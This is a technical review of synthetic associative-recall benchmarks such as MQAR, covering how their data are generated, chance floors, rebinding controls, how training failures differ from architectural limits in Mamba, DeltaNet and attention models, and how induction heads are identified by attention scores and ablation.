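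Most sequences contain positions that belong to neither a pair nor a query. If the generator leaves them blank, the model can locate the useful tokens without using their content. *DART* (2026) follows a harder variant from the work on Mamba-2, which fills these positions with random tokens. However, random filler may contain a table key by accident. In a sequence of 256 tokens with 32 pairs, 32 queries and 8,192 symbols, 160 positions hold filler. Any given key has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in the filler, and about half of those appearances come before its query, so roughly 1 percent of queries have two earlier matches, only one of which is intended.

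The generator can keep filler from being mistaken for a key-value pair by leaving the table's keys out of it. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) instead scatters the pairs through the filler and puts a special marker token before each pair and before the query. Keys, values and filler can then share one vocabulary, because only marked pairs count.

The answers themselves should not appear in the input. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, use a layout like this one:

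| | |
|---|---|
| Input | A 2 C 3 F 9 C 7 4 1 F 5 A 8 |
| Correct output | \* \* \* \* \* \* 3 \* \* \* 9 \* 2 \* |

An asterisk marks a position that doesn't count towards the training loss. A random 7 follows the second C, where ordinary text would continue with the answer, 3. If the 3 were there and the same key came up again, the model could copy the recent answer instead of using the table.

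If the answers are visible and every key comes up exactly once, a model can also rule out the values it has already seen as answers and guess among the rest. Dennis and colleagues put the accuracy of this strategy at 0.34 for 8 pairs, which is the average of 1/8, 1/7 and so on up to 1. For 32 pairs, the same average is 0.13, about four times the accuracy of a plain guess. They prevented this strategy by drawing the questions with replacement, so that a key may come up twice or not at all, and by masking the answers. Masking alone should be enough, since a model that never sees the earlier answers cannot rule them out.

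### How the pair reaches the model

The task tests whether a model can associate a key with its value only if the generator presents them as separate tokens. If one position contains both, as in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the pair is already joined and one layer can be enough. With separate tokens, the model must join them before it can retrieve the value, and a pure attention model needs a second layer for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a model with only two attention layers, one head each, and no feed-forward networks.

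When the two tokens are always adjacent, relative position is enough to join them. Koren and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer Mamba can then solve MQAR perfectly with a convolution of width two. In their construction, each symbol has its own orthogonal direction. A query q then produces the output

y = Σ x(τ)·⟨x(τ−1), q⟩,

where the sum runs over all positions τ so far. The inner product is 1 where the preceding token is the queried key and 0 elsewhere, so only the correct value remains. The weights that find the preceding token don't depend on the symbols at all.

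A fixed shift fails if the distance between key and value varies. In "A x 2 C x x 3", the token before each value is filler, and no single shift reaches both keys. The model has to use content, for instance by joining each digit to the most recent capital letter. The generator must also supply a cue that makes the pairing unambiguous. If the filler contained capital letters too, nothing in the sequence would show which one belongs to the 3. Associative Treecall, the companion task of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, uses the structure of a grammar as the cue.

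An adjacent-pair task therefore cannot distinguish a model that binds items by content from one that binds each token to its neighbour. This matters a great deal for conclusions about association in general, though it may not matter for a study of retrieval.

### Floors

A floor is the score a model can reach without binding keys to values. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) tests models on tables of K key-value pairs whose values come from a set of 26. A model that guesses at random from all 26 is right with probability 1/26, or about 0.038. A model that guesses at random from the values in the table is right with probability 1/K if all the values differ.

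With 32 pairs and 26 values, some values must repeat, and a guess may be right by coincidence. Picking a random entry from the table then succeeds with probability

1/K + (1 − 1/K)/26,

which is 0.068 for K = 32, the figure that Boesch and Wee report. They call this the strongest strategy without binding, but always giving the most common value in the table does better. An attention head could do this by averaging all the values in the table with equal weights, without looking at a single key. The table compares the strategies for 26 values drawn independently; the last column is approximate.

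| Pairs | Any of the 26 values | 1/K | Random entry in the table | Most common value in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.068 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.12 at 32 pairs is three times the 1/26 floor but may still involve no retrieval. If the generator draws distinct values from a larger set, all the table-based strategies score only 1/K.

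### The rebinding control

A floor covers only strategies that the researcher has thought of. Boesch and Wee's rebinding control doesn't require the researcher to list them. They reshuffle the values in each test sequence so that keys and values form new pairs, then count how often a trained model still gives the old answer. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" might become "A 3 C 9 F 1 D 2". For the query C, a model that uses the pairing now answers 9, so its score for the old answer, 3, drops sharply. A model that picks a value for any other reason, such as how common it is, gives 3 as often as before, because the table still contains the same four digits.

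With 16 pairs, one of their recurrent models scored 0.998 on the original sequences and 0.024 against the old answers after reshuffling. Another, with 32 pairs, fell from 0.382 to 0.073, so even its modest accuracy came mostly from binding. One-layer attention models scored 0.11 to 0.17 both before and after. Those scores are well above the 0.068 floor, so comparing them with the floor alone would have suggested a weak ability to retrieve.

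The control shows that the output depends on which value goes with which key, but it doesn't show which components use the pairing or in which layer.

### Collision keys

If distractors never contain the table's keys, a recurrent model can learn to store certain symbols and ignore the rest. Boesch and Wee prevent this with collision keys. After a table of four pairs, their generator adds decoy pairs that reuse those keys with new random values. The correct answer is the key's first value, the one in the table. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C 5 A 7 C", the answer is 3, although 5 followed C more recently.

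The shortest sequences, of 64 tokens, contain 24 decoy pairs, or six per key on average. A model that uses only position and picks any value from the table is right about 26 percent of the time. One that uses only the key and picks at random among the seven or so values that have followed it would be right about 16 percent of the time. A model that always returns the latest value would be near chance (1/54, or 1.9 percent). To do well, a model must use both the key match and the order of the pairs.

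If the last value counts instead, the task tests whether a model can overwrite. The delta rule at full strength would do well on that version but badly on collision keys, unless another part of the model stopped it from writing the decoys. Results on repeated keys are hard to interpret unless the report states which occurrence counts.

### The main variants

*Haystack retrieval* uses few pairs and a great deal of filler, and a model that does well on MQAR can still fail at it. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, tested Mamba-2 on both tasks at about 1,000 tokens. The model answered 96.54 percent of queries correctly in MQAR and 0.10 percent in a haystack with a single pair. Boesch and Wee also found recurrent models that stored 32 pairs but failed on four pairs in a haystack. A change in training removed this failure.

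*Multi-token recall* uses keys and values that span several tokens. The fuzzy recall task in Mechanistic Architecture Design, a collection of synthetic tests for new architectures, already used them. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) combined them with the layout of MQAR and added overlapping keys. One key may be a prefix of another, such as "k11 k8" and "k11 k8 k3", so matching only the last token or two can lead to the wrong pair. The harder versions have 32 pairs, keys and values of up to 12 tokens, and sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

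All of Rochau's models averaged at least 99.9 percent on the easy tier, which is ordinary MQAR. Their averages ranged from 22.2 to 96.9 percent on the medium tier and from 1.1 to 82.6 percent on the hard tier. Attention scored lowest on both the medium and hard tiers, which is surprising because it stores every token. Rochau notes that the search over learning rates did not exhaust the tuning of attention, so the result may reflect training.

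In *joint recall*, the value depends on a context as well as a key. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, note that "pay with" should be completed by "dollar" in the United States and "pound" in Britain. Their table has n_c contexts and n_k keys, with a value for every combination. In "A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1", the capital letters are contexts, and the query "B a" has the answer 1. The model must associate each value with the key just before it and with a context at a varying distance. For example, A is two places before the 3 and four places before the 2. A recurrent model must store n_c × n_k values, so its state must grow in proportion to that product.

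*Palindrome* and *copying* tasks have no keys, and the model simply reproduces a random sequence backwards or forwards. When the length is fixed, each output token comes from a known position, so a model can solve either task by position alone. A model can also copy by matching, as in the construction by Jelassi and colleagues, but a high score doesn't show that it uses matching.

| Task | Small example | Correct output | What it tests |
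|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR | A 2 C 3 F 9, then C and A | 3, 2 | Several retrievals from one table |
| Fuzzy or multi-token recall | A B 2, A B C 3, then A B C | 3 | Matching whole keys that overlap |
| Haystack retrieval | C 3, long filler, then C | 3 | Keeping a few pairs through irrelevant input |
| Joint recall | A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1, then B a | 1 | Matching a context and a key together |
| Palindrome | 7 4 9 | 9 4 7 | Storing order, without keys |
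| Copying | 7 4 9 | 7 4 9 | Storing a whole sequence, by position or by matching |

### A specification to code

The following generator produces sequences of 256 tokens with 32 pairs and 16 queries. Positions run from 1 to 256.

1. Use symbols 1 to 4,096 as keys and 4,097 to 8,192 as values.
2. For each sequence, draw 32 different keys and 32 different values at random. Write them as adjacent pairs in positions 1 to 64.
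3. Fill positions 65 to 256 with random symbols from the whole vocabulary, leaving out the 64 symbols in the table.
4. Choose 16 of the 96 odd positions from 65 to 255 at random. Replace the filler there with 16 different keys from the table, in random order.
5. At each of these positions, set the target to the value that belongs to the key. Ignore all other positions in the loss, and never write an answer into the input.
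6. Generate 100,000 training sequences and 3,000 test sequences, the sizes used in *Zoology*, with different random seeds. Accuracy is the share of the 48,000 test queries for which the correct value has the highest score.
7. Report two floors with the accuracy: 1/4,096, or 0.0002, for guessing any value, and 1/32, or 0.031, for guessing one from the table.
8. For the rebinding control, draw a number s from 1 to 31 for each test sequence and move every value s pairs along, returning to the start after the last pair. Leave the rest of the sequence unchanged. Score the outputs against both the new and the old values. A model that retrieves should keep its accuracy on the new values and score close to zero on the old ones. One that guesses from the table scores 0.031 on both.

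Three changes turn this into a test of something else:

- **Collision keys.** Write 64 decoy pairs in positions 65 to 192, two for each table key, in random order and with values from outside the table. Place the queries in 16 of the 32 odd positions from 193 to 255. The table's value remains correct. Using only the key, a model can reach 1/3, and always returning the latest value scores zero.
- **Varying distance.** Add 64 new symbols to the vocabulary and put between zero and three of them, at random, between each key and its value. The table now takes up at most 160 positions. Add filler up to position 160 if it is shorter, and place the queries in odd positions from 161 to 255. A shift by one token joins the right key to its value in only about a quarter of the pairs.
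- **Joined pairs.** Put each pair in a single position by concatenating the embeddings of key and value, and leave the value half blank at the queries. The table then takes up 32 positions, and the model has only to retrieve.

In miniature, with C as the query, the versions look like this:

| Version | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 K 5 C | 3 |
| Rebinding control | A 3 C 9 F 1 D 2 K 5 C | 9 |
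| Collision keys | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C 5 A 7 C | 3 |
| Varying distance | A x 2 C x x 3 F 9 D x 1 K 5 C | 3 |
| Joined pairs | (A,2) (C,3) (F,9) (D,1) (K,5) (C,–) | 3 |

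## Telling a missing mechanism from a failed training run

A model that scores near the floor on a well-designed recall task has failed to retrieve, but the score doesn't show why. The architecture may be unable to solve the task with any weights, as with one layer of pure attention on long lists. Its recurrent state may be too small for the number of pairs. Or weights that solve the task may exist, but training did not find them.

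One successful run proves that an architecture can solve the task at that size. A failed run proves much less, because another learning rate or random seed might have succeeded. Researchers therefore change one thing at a time and watch how the score responds:

| Cause of the low score | What to change | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture has no solution | Learning rate, width, seed | The score stays at the floor until the missing component is added |
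| The recurrent state is too small | Number of pairs, state size | The score falls gradually as pairs are added and recovers with a larger state |
| Training missed the solution | Learning rate, starting weights, order of examples, seed | The same architecture solves the task in some runs |

The causes can overlap. A larger state, for example, may also make a solution easier to find.

### Learning rates, width and depth

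In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Destiny Okpekpe and Antonio Orvieto asked how much of the gap between recurrent models and attention comes from training. They trained models with one or two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, in more than 3,000 runs. They searched a fine grid of learning rates, used three seeds, and reported the best learning rate for each configuration.

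Two-layer attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena had near-zero accuracy at most learning rates and did well at only a few. The coarser grid in *Zoology* had missed some of the learning rates that worked. With the finer grid, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width, although earlier results had suggested that recurrent models need a width close to the sequence length. Hyena also improved but remained well behind attention at small widths, so the learning rate explains only part of its deficit.

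With one layer, recurrent models improved as they became wider, and a tuned Mamba solved the task. Attention did not improve with width. It got about one pair per sequence right in every setting, which Okpekpe and Orvieto interpret as a possible shortage of memory. But a model guessing among the values in the table would also get about one right per sequence, however many pairs there were, so the attention model probably retrieved nothing.

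Width and depth also matter when researchers match models by their number of parameters. On the copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto found:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A comparison that matched parameters by adding layers would have found Mamba almost unable to copy.

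DeltaNet, which updates its state with the delta rule, was the only recurrent model about as tolerant of changes in the learning rate as attention. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that the decay in Mamba and Mamba-2 weakens the training signal from distant tokens.

### Changing only the starting weights

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested a related idea by changing the weights from which training starts. A Mamba layer's output at position i is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight on position j is

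C(i)ᵀ · A(j+1)···A(i) · B(j),

where C(i) and B(j) are vectors computed from tokens i and j, and the A's are decay factors. C plays the part of an attention query and B that of an attention key. If every decay factor is 0.95, a token 100 places back keeps only 0.6 percent of its weight. At 0.999 it keeps about 90 percent.

Mimetic initialisation sets the decay factors close to 1 and correlates the matrices that produce B and C, so that similar tokens respond to each other. The layer therefore starts training close to linear attention. Two further settings fix the size of each write and make the short convolution pass every token through unchanged. Trockman and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the four settings, with ten seeds each, on copying strings of 50 symbols. For the original Mamba, only the decay setting had a large effect. For Mamba-2, the decay, correlation and convolution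 settings reinforced one another, and many runs reached 100 percent accuracy.

On MQAR, a two-layer Mamba-2 with default initialization broke down at about 900 tokens, while mimetic initialization let it fit 1,800 or more. On copying, a state dimension of 32 with mimetic initialization did about as well as 512 with the default. Copying capacity grew roughly in proportion to state size with mimetic initialization but hardly grew with the default. Testing larger states with only the default initialization would therefore have shown little about how much they can hold.

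Mamba models pretrained on text provide similar evidence. Fine-tuning one on copying or recall gave results similar to training from scratch with the mimetic start, and some layers of a pretrained model already had weak decay and correlated matrices. However, Trockman and colleagues tried only three learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.001. Okpekpe and Orvieto found narrow windows of workable learning rates, so a finer search might have reduced the advantage of the mimetic start.

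### Holding the state fixed

Recurrent models differ in several components at once, so comparing whole architectures can't show which component matters. Boesch and Wee trained one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and exactly 1,024 numbers of recurrent state, switching components on and off one at a time. The state has more than enough capacity to store 32 values drawn from 26 symbols, since the values contain about 150 bits of information and the state holds 32,768 bits at 32-bit precision. Interference could still limit recall, because attention keys of width 32 have at most 32 orthogonal directions.

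They tested four ways of updating the state. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay. Mamba-2 only lets old content fade. RWKV-7, another recurrent model, has a removal term that erases old values much as the delta rule does, and they trained it with and without that term. At 32 pairs and a shared learning rate, mean recall was:

| State update | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
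|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without the removal term | 0.390 | 0.958 |

The short, four-token convolution made the largest difference. The removal term added 0.26 without the convolution but only 0.03 with it. A study that compared a model without a convolution to a standard Mamba, which has one, could easily mistake the effect of the convolution for an effect of the state update.

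A model that generates token by token must keep the last three inputs to the convolution, roughly 288 extra numbers in Gated DeltaNet. Boesch and Wee don't count these as recurrent state. The stored inputs contain only the most recent tokens, so they can't store the table, and the extra memory is unlikely to explain the gain.

Tuning the learning rate shrank the gap between Gated DeltaNet with and without the convolution from 0.47 to 0.13. At the best of three rates, the model reached 0.999 with the convolution and 0.870 without it. The best rate for the version without the convolution was also the highest that Boesch and Wee tried, so 0.870 may still understate what that version can do. Mamba-2 without the convolution, by contrast, never exceeded 0.172, which is close to the score of about 0.12 that a model gets by always giving the most common value in the table.

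### Whether short convolutions are necessary

Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that neither Based nor Mamba learned recall without a short convolution. But when Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba and tuned the learning rate, accuracy fell by one percentage point.

| Study | Model | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Rathi and colleagues | Based and Mamba | Did not learn the task | Learned the task |
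| Okpekpe and Orvieto | One-layer Mamba, tuned | 98% | 99% |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | One-layer attention | 2% | 99% |
| Boesch and Wee | Gated DeltaNet, tuned | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| Boesch and Wee | Mamba-2, tuned only without the convolution | 17.2% | 59.2% |

For one-layer attention, the convolution supplies an association step that the architecture lacks. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that applying it to either the attention keys or the attention values alone was enough, but applying it only to the attention queries left accuracy at 2 percent. The results for attention keys and attention queries fit the induction circuit, in which the attention key has to include the preceding token and the attention query does not. The result for attention values is harder to explain, because the head still cannot choose the 3 by the letter before it. The feed-forward network after the layer may help with the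 recall.

For recurrent models, the convolution appears to help training considerably but not to be strictly required. Boesch and Wee report that all their models solved every setting at width 128, so the convolution may matter most when the state is small. The studies also used different versions of Mamba. Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which reached 0.592 with the convolution. The official implementation reached 0.867 at the same state size and 0.955 after tuning. Their figure of 0.172 is therefore weak evidence about what a well-trained Mamba-2 could do without its convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not establish where their convolution-free Mamba joins a key to its value.

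### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee next gave two-layer models only four pairs, followed by distractors and one query at the end. The recurrent models scored between 0.014 and 0.023 in all 45 runs (chance was 0.019). The attention models scored 1.000 in every run. The recurrent models failed as completely at 64 tokens as at 256, even though a one-layer Gated DeltaNet with the convolution had stored 32 pairs almost perfectly.

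Too little state would have lowered scores gradually as the number of pairs grew, and forgetting would have lowered them at longer distances. Boesch and Wee concluded that the models had never learned to store the table and ignore the distractors.

To test this, they kept the model and the task and changed only the training sequences. They used a distance curriculum, in which the gap between table and query varied at random from zero to the maximum during training, and tested only at the maximum gap. The same Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored 1.000, up from 0.021. This model processed the sequence in both directions, but a forward-only version also learned the task in some runs.

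Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, give the opposite explanation for a similar failure. They trained Mamba-2 models with 50 million parameters on MQAR with 4 to 32 pairs and gaps of 64 to 4,096 tokens, and accuracy was about 3 percent in every case. They attribute this to a structural limit, in which decay erases stored pairs as the gap grows, but accuracy was no better at the shortest gap than at the longest. With four pairs, guessing among the stored values would have scored 25 percent, so these models had apparently not even learned to answer with one of those values. In the same study, a Mamba-2 with about one million parameters, trained on other retrieval tasks, averaged 55 percent on MQAR. The larger models' failure therefore looks more like failed training than an architectural limit.

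Sridhar and Johansen have better evidence for forgetting from another test, in which the small model's accuracy on a single hidden pair fell from 88.6 percent at 64 tokens to 37.3 percent at 1,024 and 2.0 percent at 2,048. But they trained it only at 64 tokens, so the decline also reflects a failure to generalise to longer inputs.

### Seeds that solve the task and seeds that do not

The curriculum did not always work. Boesch and Wee counted a seed as successful if its accuracy exceeded 0.8. At 256 and 512 tokens, they used collision keys, where decoy pairs reuse the table's keys.

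| Training | Tokens | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance, four queries per sequence | 64 | 1 of 10 |
| Random distance, one query | 64 | 7 of 10 |
| Random distance, four queries | 64 | 6 of 10 |
| Random distance | 256 | 0 of 9 |
| Distance grows on a fixed schedule | 256 | 4 of 5 |
| Distance grows on a fixed schedule | 512 | 0 of 6 |
| Distance grows only while accuracy stays above 0.6 | 512 | 6 of 6 |

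Boesch and Wee blame interference from the distractors and sparse supervision, since each sequence originally had only one query. But adding queries alone barely helped, so variety in the distances seems to matter more than the number of training signals. They had tried two learning rates and up to four times as many training steps in the nine failures at 256 tokens.

The mean can be a poor summary of such runs. Of the ten seeds trained with random distances and one query, five reached 1.00, two scored 0.82 and 0.92, one stopped at 0.58, and two stayed at 0.13 or below. Their mean is 0.75, but most seeds either solved the task or learned little. Small samples can also mislead. DeltaNet without decay led the version with decay by 0.32 after three seeds, but by only 0.04 after 20, which is well within chance. In their discussion, Boesch and Wee still attribute the 0.32 difference to decay.

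The results across seeds also bear on the dispute over convolutions. With collision keys at 64 tokens and a curriculum that gradually increased the distance, Gated DeltaNet succeeded in nine of ten seeds with the short convolution and in none of ten without it. At this scale, the curriculum that enabled the full model to succeed could not replace the convolution.

Boesch and Wee limit their claims to synthetic tasks and models of width 32 or 128, and say that the size of each component's effect applies only to a small state. They report that in a companion study with language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, a curriculum paced by the model's progress again raised the success rate. But every converted model that solved recall on its training tokens fell to chance on tokens held out from training. The curriculum therefore taught recall of the training tokens rather than a general ability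 to retrieve.

### Why induction circuits appear suddenly

Research on attention models helps explain why seeds either succeed or fail. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads in the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied formed within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced abrupt learning in a small attention model and described the induction head with three parameters.

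Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training to find out what causes the jump in accuracy. Their two-layer attention models saw two images with random labels and then had to label another image from one of the two classes. Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for a long time, because the models had learned only to choose between the two labels present, and then rose quickly to 99.99 percent. Singh and colleagues identified three parts of the computation that must develop together: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label to the output. They fixed some of these parts at their correct form from the first step of training, so that the model had to learn only the rest. Label copying developed smoothly when they fixed the other two parts, and matching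 also developed much more smoothly when they fixed the other two.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, with loss

½(1 − a·b·c)².

Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate b·c·(1 − a·b·c). If all three start at 0.01, each initially grows at about 0.0001 per unit of time, and they take about 98 units to reach 0.5. If they start at 0.005, they take about 198. With b and c already fixed at 1, a goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 0.7 units. If training stopped after 150 units, a model that started at 0.005 would appear incapable, even though it would have succeeded starting from 0.01.

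Olsson and colleagues effectively gave models one of these parts in advance by letting each attention key mix with the previous token's key. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. A short convolution may similarly speed up training in recurrent models, since it makes the association step easy to learn.

The parts don't develop at the same time. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, found that models first learn which tokens commonly follow each other, and only later the induction head. The output associations come first, and they provide the signal from which the attention queries and keys can learn. Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues prove a similar order in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, for a simplified two-layer transformer that starts from zero weights:

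1. With untrained attention, the model averages everything in the input. The average contains a little of the right answer, so the output layer learns to use it, in time proportional to the number of pairs N.
2. The second layer learns to match the query, using the weak trace of each key that the untrained first layer leaves at the value's position. This takes time proportional to N².
3. The first layer then receives a strong signal and quickly learns to attend to the preceding key.

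If the quadratic growth holds for ordinary models, doubling the number of pairs quadruples the training needed. With a fixed number of training steps, recall would fall as pairs are added, even if the memory had room for all of them. So the gradual decline that normally indicates a small state could also come from ending training too early.

The jump doesn't seem to depend on special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training, and that the heads still formed when 95 percent of the samples in the critical window were masked. The type of attention may matter more. The theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) covers the head that copies the previous token and predicts a discontinuous change for softmax attention but a more gradual one for linear attention.

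It is uncertain how much of this applies to Boesch and Wee's recurrent models. A long plateau could explain why some of their seeds had learned nothing when training ended, and short distances may give such a model an early signal. But quadrupling the training steps did not help at 256 tokens, so if those models were on a plateau, it lasted beyond the end of the longer training.

### A checklist for recall experiments

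1. **Tune every model separately.** Try learning rates in steps of about a factor of two until the score falls on both sides of the best one, and publish the whole curve. Include any ablated version in the search.
2. **Vary width and depth separately.** Equal parameter counts can favour either architecture, depending on where the parameters go.
3. **Match the recurrent state.** Give its size in numbers, including anything a convolution has to keep. Then enlarge it with training retuned, and check whether the model can recall more pairs.
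4. **Train longer when the task has more pairs.** Otherwise a slow start can look like a full memory. Continue some failed runs well past the usual stopping point.
5. **Change the training signal before blaming the architecture.** Vary the distance between table and query, and try different starting weights. Test at the full distance, and include a model known to solve the task.
6. **Use at least ten seeds.** If one seed in ten succeeds, three seeds will all fail 73 percent of the time. Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.
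7. **Report success rates.** Fix the threshold in advance and list every seed's score. Compare rates with a test for small counts, such as Fisher's exact test. It gives p = 0.02 for 7 of 10 against 1 of 10, but 0.58 for 3 of 10 against 1 of 10.

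## Finding candidate heads by attention scores and ablation

Once a model answers recall queries reliably, researchers can look for the components that produce the answers. In a transformer, they usually start by using attention scores to find heads that attend to the right positions. They then ablate, or disable, those heads to test whether the model's answers depend on them.

### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

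The researcher feeds the model N random tokens, followed by the same N tokens in the same order. At position i in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, which is at position i − N + 1. Writing a(i, j) for the attention weight from position i to position j, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score as

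I = (1/(N−1)) · Σ a(i, i−N+1),

where i runs from N+1 to 2N−1. Many papers call this the prefix-matching score. The previous-token score is the average of a(i, i−1), and it should be high for the head that performs the association step in the two-layer circuit.

Take the sequence "C 3 F 9 C 3 F 9", with N = 4. These are invented attention weights for one head, with the entries that count towards the induction score in bold:

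| From | 1: C | 2: 3 | 3: F | 4: 9 | 5: C | 6: 3 | 7: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: C | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 6: 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| 7: F | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The induction score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.60. The previous-token score over the same rows is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.08. A head that spread its attention evenly would get 0.17 on both, so a sequence this short separates heads poorly. With 128 tokens, the same head would get an induction score of about 0.005.

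*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, November 2026) used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. It counted a head as an induction head if its score exceeded 0.3 and as a previous-token head if its score exceeded 0.5. An untrained model scored about 0.006 on induction. Both thresholds are far above chance, but their exact values are a convention.

Attention weights indicate where a head reads, but not what it writes. Olsson and colleagues therefore added a copying score. They convert the head's output directly into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. They subtract the mean logit, set negative values to zero, and compute the attended token's share of what remains:

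share = max(0, ℓ(t) − ℓ̄) / Σ max(0, ℓ(v) − ℓ̄),

where t is the attended token, ℓ̄ is the mean logit, and the sum runs over the tokens in the random test sequence. They then rescale the share so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token and −1 means it raises only others.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that matched the prefix but had negative copying scores. The copying score also excludes any effect that passes through later layers. In a 40-layer model, a head that attends to the matching word across English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process this head's output further.

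These scores also cannot distinguish the two-layer circuit from Q-composition, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the matching key, because the later head attends to the same token in both cases. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of Q-composition in GPT-2.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Bajaj and colleagues used 1,000 tokens repeated once and report induction scores, averaged over all heads, of 0.26 to 0.54 in four model families. Under their formula, the average head in one version of Mistral would put more than half its attention on a single token out of more than a thousand. That is hard to believe, so the reported figures are probably on a different scale, though the ranking of heads may still be sound.

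A model trained only on key-value lists has never seen a whole sequence repeat, so it is safer to measure attention on the recall sequences. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the relevant attention weight is from the query C at position 9 to the value 3 at position 4. The researcher must also repeat the search for every trained model. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialised transformer body three times, varying the embeddings, tokenizer and order of the data. Of the 144 heads, 12 passed the induction threshold in at least one run, but none passed it in all three.

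### The evidence of Olsson and colleagues

The scores became widely used because of the study by Olsson and colleagues in 2022. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training:

- small models with one to six layers and only attention;
- small models with one to six layers and feed-forward networks;
- full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters;
- one- and two-layer models whose attention keys could mix with the previous token's key, and matching controls.

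One measure of in-context learning is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of prediction error based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats within a narrow window early in training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window.

This timing could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in general, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form. They had only about 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, against 200 of each small one, so the match in timing is less precise for large models.

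They tested causation by ablating heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. They had no ablations of the full-scale models, partly because the cost of ablating every head grows faster than model size. Their own ratings of the evidence differ accordingly:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
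|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the attention keys shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads | Strong, causal | Strong for some role, medium for the main role | None |
| Explaining the heads from their weights | Strong for some role, weak for the main role | Strong for some role | Medium for some role |

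For the largest models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning also rests on an analogy with small models and on examples of heads with more abstract behaviour, such as the head that matched words across languages.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the attention patterns more directly. He replaced each head's pattern in two-layer models with an idealised one and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 percent of the damage. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches and to the first token avoided about 65 percent, and adding matches on two tokens avoided another 10 percent, which left about a quarter of the damage.

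### What to put in place of an ablated head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, whereas mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of inputs. If the output is a constant plus a part that depends on the input, zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the input-dependent part. Later layers may rely on the constant even if it contains no information about the sequence.

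Fittschen and colleagues found a striking case of this in the first feed-forward network of a 12-layer transformer:

| First feed-forward network | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score | Loss on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| Output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| Output replaced by its mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |

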